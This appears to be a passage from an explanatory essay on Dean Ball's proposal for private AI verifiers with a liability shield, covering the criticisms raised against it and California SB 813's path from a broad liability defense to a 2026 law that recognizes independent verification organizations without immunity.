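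Hadfield treats this uncertainty as a reason to experiment. She complains that AI governance has defaulted to rules about process, such as keeping logs and appointing officials, without anyone testing whether they work. She would rather judge verifiers by results, which is easiest when the results can be counted. For instance, insurers can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers, but Ball's proposal excludes self-driving cars. Freedman concedes that some AI harms have no human benchmark, and that for others the first incident could be so catastrophic that it would hardly matter whether the developer had followed the rules.

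In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a broader case for private experiments. These include companies' own rules and regulatory sandboxes, in which a state relaxes some penalties in exchange for information. He argues that even a startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, so it can learn faster than a state whether a safeguard works, and that customers who dislike its rules can leave. He admits that companies may hide their results, especially when a safeguard helps the public but hurts the business, and he proposes sandboxes to address this. Ball could adopt something similar by requiring verifiers to publish their methods and findings. But customer choice does little for the people whose lawsuits Ball's shield would block, because victims of a fraud committed with someone else's AI account can't protect themselves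 by switching providers.

Ball's best defense is that a certificate would only have to show that a developer took more care than usual. Negligence law doesn't demand perfect safety either. This is a fair answer to people who want proof of safety before any certificate, but a less convincing defense of the full safe harbor, which would stop a court from considering whether the test was adequate. A rebuttable presumption suits immature tests better because victims could show that the verifier had missed something obvious.

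### Risks that the standard leaves out

Suppose a verifier requires developers to watch for accounts that send thousands of near-identical messages, and fraudsters switch to writing a different message for each victim. A developer that can be sued has a reason to look for the new pattern, since a jury may later decide that a careful company would have noticed it. A certified developer has much less reason to look until the verifier updates its standard. Freedman argues that government rules become a minimum, which companies hand to a compliance department that only checks whether each rule is met. A verifier's standard could easily become the same kind of minimum if meeting it were enough to block a lawsuit.

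How much a liability shield would reduce safety depends on how well liability works today. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability would do much about many of the most serious AI risks. They argue that companies facing more liability buy more insurance, and insurers then decide which precautions to demand. They looked at how insurers handled this role in cybersecurity. Insurers had little data on attacks, and in 2019 and 2020 an unexpected wave of ransomware claims led them to double or triple many premiums. They mostly judged clients by questionnaire, since a more thorough inspection might have driven those clients to a competitor. Premiums depended largely on revenue or industry, so better security earned little discount. After an attack, insurers also sent in lawyers, some of whom preferred not to record which defenses had been in place in case the record came up in court.

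This is good evidence that we shouldn't expect insurers to make AI safe, and it counts heavily against the proposal to add compulsory insurance to Ball's scheme. It is weaker evidence that liability is useless. A developer that can't buy enough insurance has to pay some of the damages itself, which gives it a reason to be careful, at least about harms that wouldn't bankrupt it. Cyber insurers were also lenient with clients for the same reason that a verifier might be. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require companies to report risks and incidents. Mandatory reporting would help Ball's scheme too, because his commission could use the data to compare verifiers.

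### When developers or governments bypass the system

The policy writer Anton Leicht criticizes Ball's proposal in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, though he shares Ball's preference for private governance.

Leicht begins with a developer that believes its next model will transform the world. It may not care about lawsuits that would arrive years after that transformation, and so may have no reason to stay certified. Leicht admits this is unlikely, but he thinks many of the ways AI could go badly wrong involve situations like it. A government agency could step in before the model's release, but a verifier would have no power over a developer that had left the certification scheme.

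The government would therefore need experts of its own, and Leicht worries that it wouldn't keep them. If verifiers handle the everyday problems, politicians have less reason to pay for a public body that can examine the most dangerous models. Ball lists giving models to the government for national security testing among the safeguards that frontier AI governance might include. But he doesn't make it a condition of certification, and a developer could escape any such condition by leaving the scheme. Hadfield and Freedman both accept that regulatory markets can't do everything, and Freedman would leave the largest harms to some other system. This answers Leicht's objection only if someone builds that system. A legislature could do so by requiring government testing of the most capable models, whether or not their developers join the scheme.

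National security concerns could also undermine the scheme. A government might exempt models developed in cooperation with it, arguing that private verifiers can't keep secrets or would slow development. Favored developers would then escape the rules that bind everyone else. Alternatively, the government could make verifiers meet expensive security requirements. Leicht prefers this option, though it would make it harder for new verifiers to enter the market and would in effect let officials decide which ones survive. Some such requirements look unavoidable, because a verifier with deep access to several frontier developers would be an obvious target for spies. Protecting what it knows is worth some loss of competition.

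Leicht's last objection is the hardest to answer. Ball describes tort liability for misuse as close to unworkable, yet his scheme needs developers to fear it. Leicht thinks there might be enough political pressure to reform liability for everyone if developers weren't offered a shield. If the largest AI companies can escape liability by joining the scheme, the old system stays in place for the next new technology. He adds that joining is hardly a free choice if the alternative is as bad as Ball says. Verifiers as a group would also face little pressure, since developers would accept mediocre ones to avoid the courts.

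Ball could reply that reforming tort law is slow and that developers need some protection in the meantime. He also says that a certificate would help developers win corporate customers, which might persuade even some with little fear of lawsuits to join. But he calls the liability shield the main incentive. If Congress capped damages for user misuse, it would fix much of what Ball dislikes about tort law, and his verifiers would have much less to offer developers.

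## What happened when California turned the idea into a bill?

In September 2026 California enacted a law that recognizes verifiers but gives no liability shield to the developers who hire them. The bill, SB 813, had started about eighteen months earlier with a much broader shield than Ball proposed.

State Senator Jerry McNerney put the plan forward as SB 813 in March 2025. He did this by replacing the text of a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, a common shortcut in Sacramento. Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored SB 813 through its advocacy arm, Meridian. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it, and the legislator is called its author.

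Ball's connection to the bill is looser. He has said he neither drafted nor reviewed any bill, but he and Gillian Hadfield both endorsed this one in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) credited Ball with helping to come up with the idea. SB 813 therefore draws on his thinking, but a flaw in its drafting isn't necessarily a flaw in his proposal.

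Fathom came to the idea of private governance partly through polling. It reports that 65% of voters would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. But voters who trust such a coalition to write rules may well still want the right to sue companies that follow those rules.

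### A broader shield than Ball's

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's texts, votes and official analyses. Under the March 2025 text, the Attorney General would designate one or more verifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), for renewable three-year terms. Each aspiring MRO would submit a plan for auditing AI systems and handling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not change it. If an MRO had certified a model or application before it caused harm, the certificate would be an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage.

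Ball wanted to protect developers only when someone misused their models, but the bill's defense covered any injury that a certified system caused, including one from a malfunction. Deployers, the companies that build a model into their own product or service, could use the defense too. Ball would also have denied protection to anyone who was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, while the bill made an exception only for intentional misconduct. If a bank learned that fraudsters were using its certified chatbot to empty customers' accounts and did nothing for a month, that would be reckless but probably not intentional, so the customers' injury claims could fail.

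The bill also assigned licensing to the Attorney General instead of an expert commission, and it would have required only one MRO, although Ball's scheme depends on competition among several. The bill left unclear whether MROs would certify companies, as Ball preferred, or their products.

### The Judiciary Committee's objections

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for the hearing on April 29, described the protection as "near total immunity." In its main example, a developer sells certified driving software to a company with a fleet of self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee added that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that doesn't know about a danger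 can't have caused harm on purpose.

Opponents gave an even more dramatic example: an armed AI drone accidentally shoots down a passenger plane, and the developer owes nothing. Both examples are fair criticisms of the March text. They are much weaker objections to Ball's plan, which excluded self-driving cars and autonomous drones and kept developers liable for recklessness. The committee's more general worries, that certified developers would do only the minimum and that MROs would compete by being lenient, apply to both the bill and his plan.

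The committee also found the rules on independence weak. The bill required each MRO to audit its own board, funding and resources every year and report the results to the Attorney General, but it set no minimum standard of independence. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify. A group that lobbies for a licensing law and hopes to hold one of the licenses has a conflict of interest. Fathom takes no corporate donations, according to its *Open Letter*, which is some reassurance, but a certification business would give it a financial interest of its own.

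Plaintiffs' lawyers, consumer advocates and industry groups all opposed the bill, for different reasons. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts already decide whether a defendant took reasonable care. The group said a company could tell the court that it had met an MRO's standards if they were good, but victims shouldn't lose their case because of poor ones. The argument is sound, though trial lawyers have a financial interest in such cases.

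A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity asked McNerney to remove the shield and said compulsory regulation would be better. The coalition also pointed out that the Attorney General would have to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant was good enough, and doubted that anyone but Fathom could meet the requirements.

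The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose MROs, and complained that the bill didn't define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to build on established standards bodies. Both groups objected that industry would have too little say. Their opposition is surprising, because companies like their members would have received near-total immunity.

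The supporters, mostly academics, argued that agencies can't keep up with AI and that independent experts could write strong standards while still answering to government. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers of an open letter for the bill. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* gave more cautious support. It cited a 2024 appeals court ruling against FINRA, the private overseer of brokerages, over FINRA's power to expel a firm without enough government oversight. It warned that MROs could face the same problem if they acquired enforcement powers.

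### How the liability protection disappeared

McNerney agreed to weaken the bill's liability protection, and the Judiciary Committee passed it 10–0. The May 2025 text replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and gave deployers no protection. MROs would now certify specific models and applications instead of companies.

The presumption was weak. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), victims could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Victims in a negligence case have to present evidence of carelessness anyway, and the same evidence could defeat the presumption. Certification would therefore have given a developer little more than a certificate to show the jury.

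The Appropriations Committee then held the bill, which stopped it for the year. The Dispatch reported that Fathom had also proposed certified private verifiers for the federal AI Action Plan, which Ball later helped draft. In October 2025, Fathom's Andrew Freedman told Axios that SB 813 would return with changes, including a different type of legal protection.

The January 2026 text deleted the presumption, leaving the bill with no legal protection. It also renamed the verifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and gave a new state commission the power to designate them. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability provision among the bill's contents, but still repeats an old estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives." The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27.

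In June the Assembly version moved further from Ball's design by having a seven-member commission, rather than the verifiers, write the standards. There would be two tiers. The lower tier covered compliance with California law, and verifiers would use the higher one to judge whether a system went well beyond what the law required. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI.

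*SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a further amendment in July that added back a provision on lawsuits, much milder than the earlier one. Under this provision, an audit that followed one of the commission's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from an AI system.

On August 24, six days before the final votes, McNerney removed the commission from the bill, along with both tiers of standards. Cost was probably one reason, since the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars. The Government Operations Agency, which already oversees the state's technology department, took over what was left.

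| Text | Who would oversee verifiers | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is an affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New commission under the Government Operations Agency | None |
| June 2026 | New commission under the Business and Consumer Services Agency | No protection, but failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability |
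| July 2026 | Same as June | Adds that an audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted law | Government Operations Agency | Keeps both the June and July provisions |

On August 30 the Assembly passed the bill 67–6 and the Senate agreed to the changes 37–0, according to the official tallies. A press release that night from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, gave the Assembly vote as 53–4. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. The Senate's last analysis listed Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode in favor, and only the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, against.

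### What the law does

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish what applicants have to submit and how it will judge them, and must develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

The final text moved back toward Ball's proposal by letting applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO reports each year on its methods and on changes in its funding, and may redact trade secrets or material that would endanger security. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and the agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

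A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it, at "reasonable market rates," provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer can still hire someone else the next year after an unfavorable one. The same threat of being replaced corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The bill was briefly stricter. On August 24 it required an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed, but the word "financial" was removed two days later. In June, Anthropic had suggested another solution, that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding.

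In a lawsuit over a large fraud, the developer could tell the jury that an auditor had checked its controls against a recognized standard. The victims could reply that the standard ignored an obvious kind of fraud, or that the developer's staff had flagged the fraudster's account and forgotten about it. The jury would weigh all of this. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do almost exactly that without a new law. The statute mainly adds an explicit statement that the audit is relevant, which makes it harder for a judge to exclude it.

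Even this modest provision is poorly drafted. The July version referred to standards "published" under the law, which made sense because a commission was then going to publish some. The enacted version refers to standards "identified" under the law, and the Business Software Alliance complained that nobody had defined them. The agency has to identify existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, but the law doesn't clearly require it to list the ones a developer's audit should follow.

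The provision also mentions an "audit" without saying that an IVO must perform it. Elsewhere the law defines a covered AI audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. In its letter of support, Anthropic distinguished such audits from the technical assessment of models, which it saw as the IVOs' specialty. A court might therefore count an ordinary auditor's review of paperwork as an "audit" but not count an IVO's tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

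### From rewarding developers to building a profession

By 2026 the case for the bill had changed. Fathom had first presented certification as a bargain in which developers would accept scrutiny in return for legal protection. The Assembly committee was more interested in who is qualified to audit AI.

In March 2025, a group of experts convened by Newsom recommended third-party assessments. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the finished law as a response to that recommendation. Legislators had found the recommendation hard to carry out. An earlier version of SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety plans, would have required yearly independent audits, but that requirement was removed before the bill passed. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that several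 other bills had lost similar clauses and that California had not yet enacted an audit requirement for AI. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent," with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the state first needed a way to decide who may audit and how.

A companion bill, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was meant to create a public registry of AI auditors. For much of the summer, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law. McNerney dropped that condition when he removed the commission, so the IVO system can start without the registry.

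### Why would a developer hire an IVO?

One reason developers might use verifiers even without a liability shield is fear of looking careless. Under the law, failing to follow a standard doesn't "solely" create liability, but victims can still cite that failure alongside other evidence. If several developers have their models assessed and one refuses, that developer's lawyers may have to explain the refusal to a jury. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill partly because it expected voluntary audits to become "a de facto expectation". If it is right, ordinary tort law could push developers toward verifiers, as long as they take the risk of lawsuits seriously.

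Fathom also expects certified companies to have a market advantage. The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that trust from customers and government buyers might be incentive enough. This is plausible for a company selling to banks or hospitals, but California has no IVOs yet, so there is no sales evidence for it.

The leading developers have meanwhile started giving outside evaluators access without getting statutory liability protection in return. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes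 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These agreements are good evidence that a developer doesn't need immunity from lawsuits to accept close inspection. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a verifier of the kind Ball described, which would set requirements and could revoke a valuable certificate from a company that failed them. METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no such power. Both companies also already had relationships with outside evaluators, so their agreements are little evidence of what developers that have never wanted any would accept.

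Legislators elsewhere may make audits compulsory. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signaled that he would sign it. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Under the draft, a federal center would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The center could revoke an IVO's license and refer developers' violations to the US Attorney General.

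Ohio also has an IVO bill, and Connecticut has proposed a pilot program. TechNet warns that developers could face conflicting rules in different states. Freedman hopes states will copy one another until the policy is national "even if it's not federal," he said in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, an article excerpted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. In the same article, Ball said that AI companies could most easily unite behind a federal standard shielding them from most liability. But the stated purposes of Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, are to require transparency, to set a three-year "national learning period" that would prevent a patchwork of AI regulations, and to "clarify and reinforce the common law," the judge-made law that includes most tort law.

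The Illinois bill and the congressional draft are closer to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory model than to Ball's voluntary one. A large developer couldn't opt out if the auditors' demands became unreasonable.
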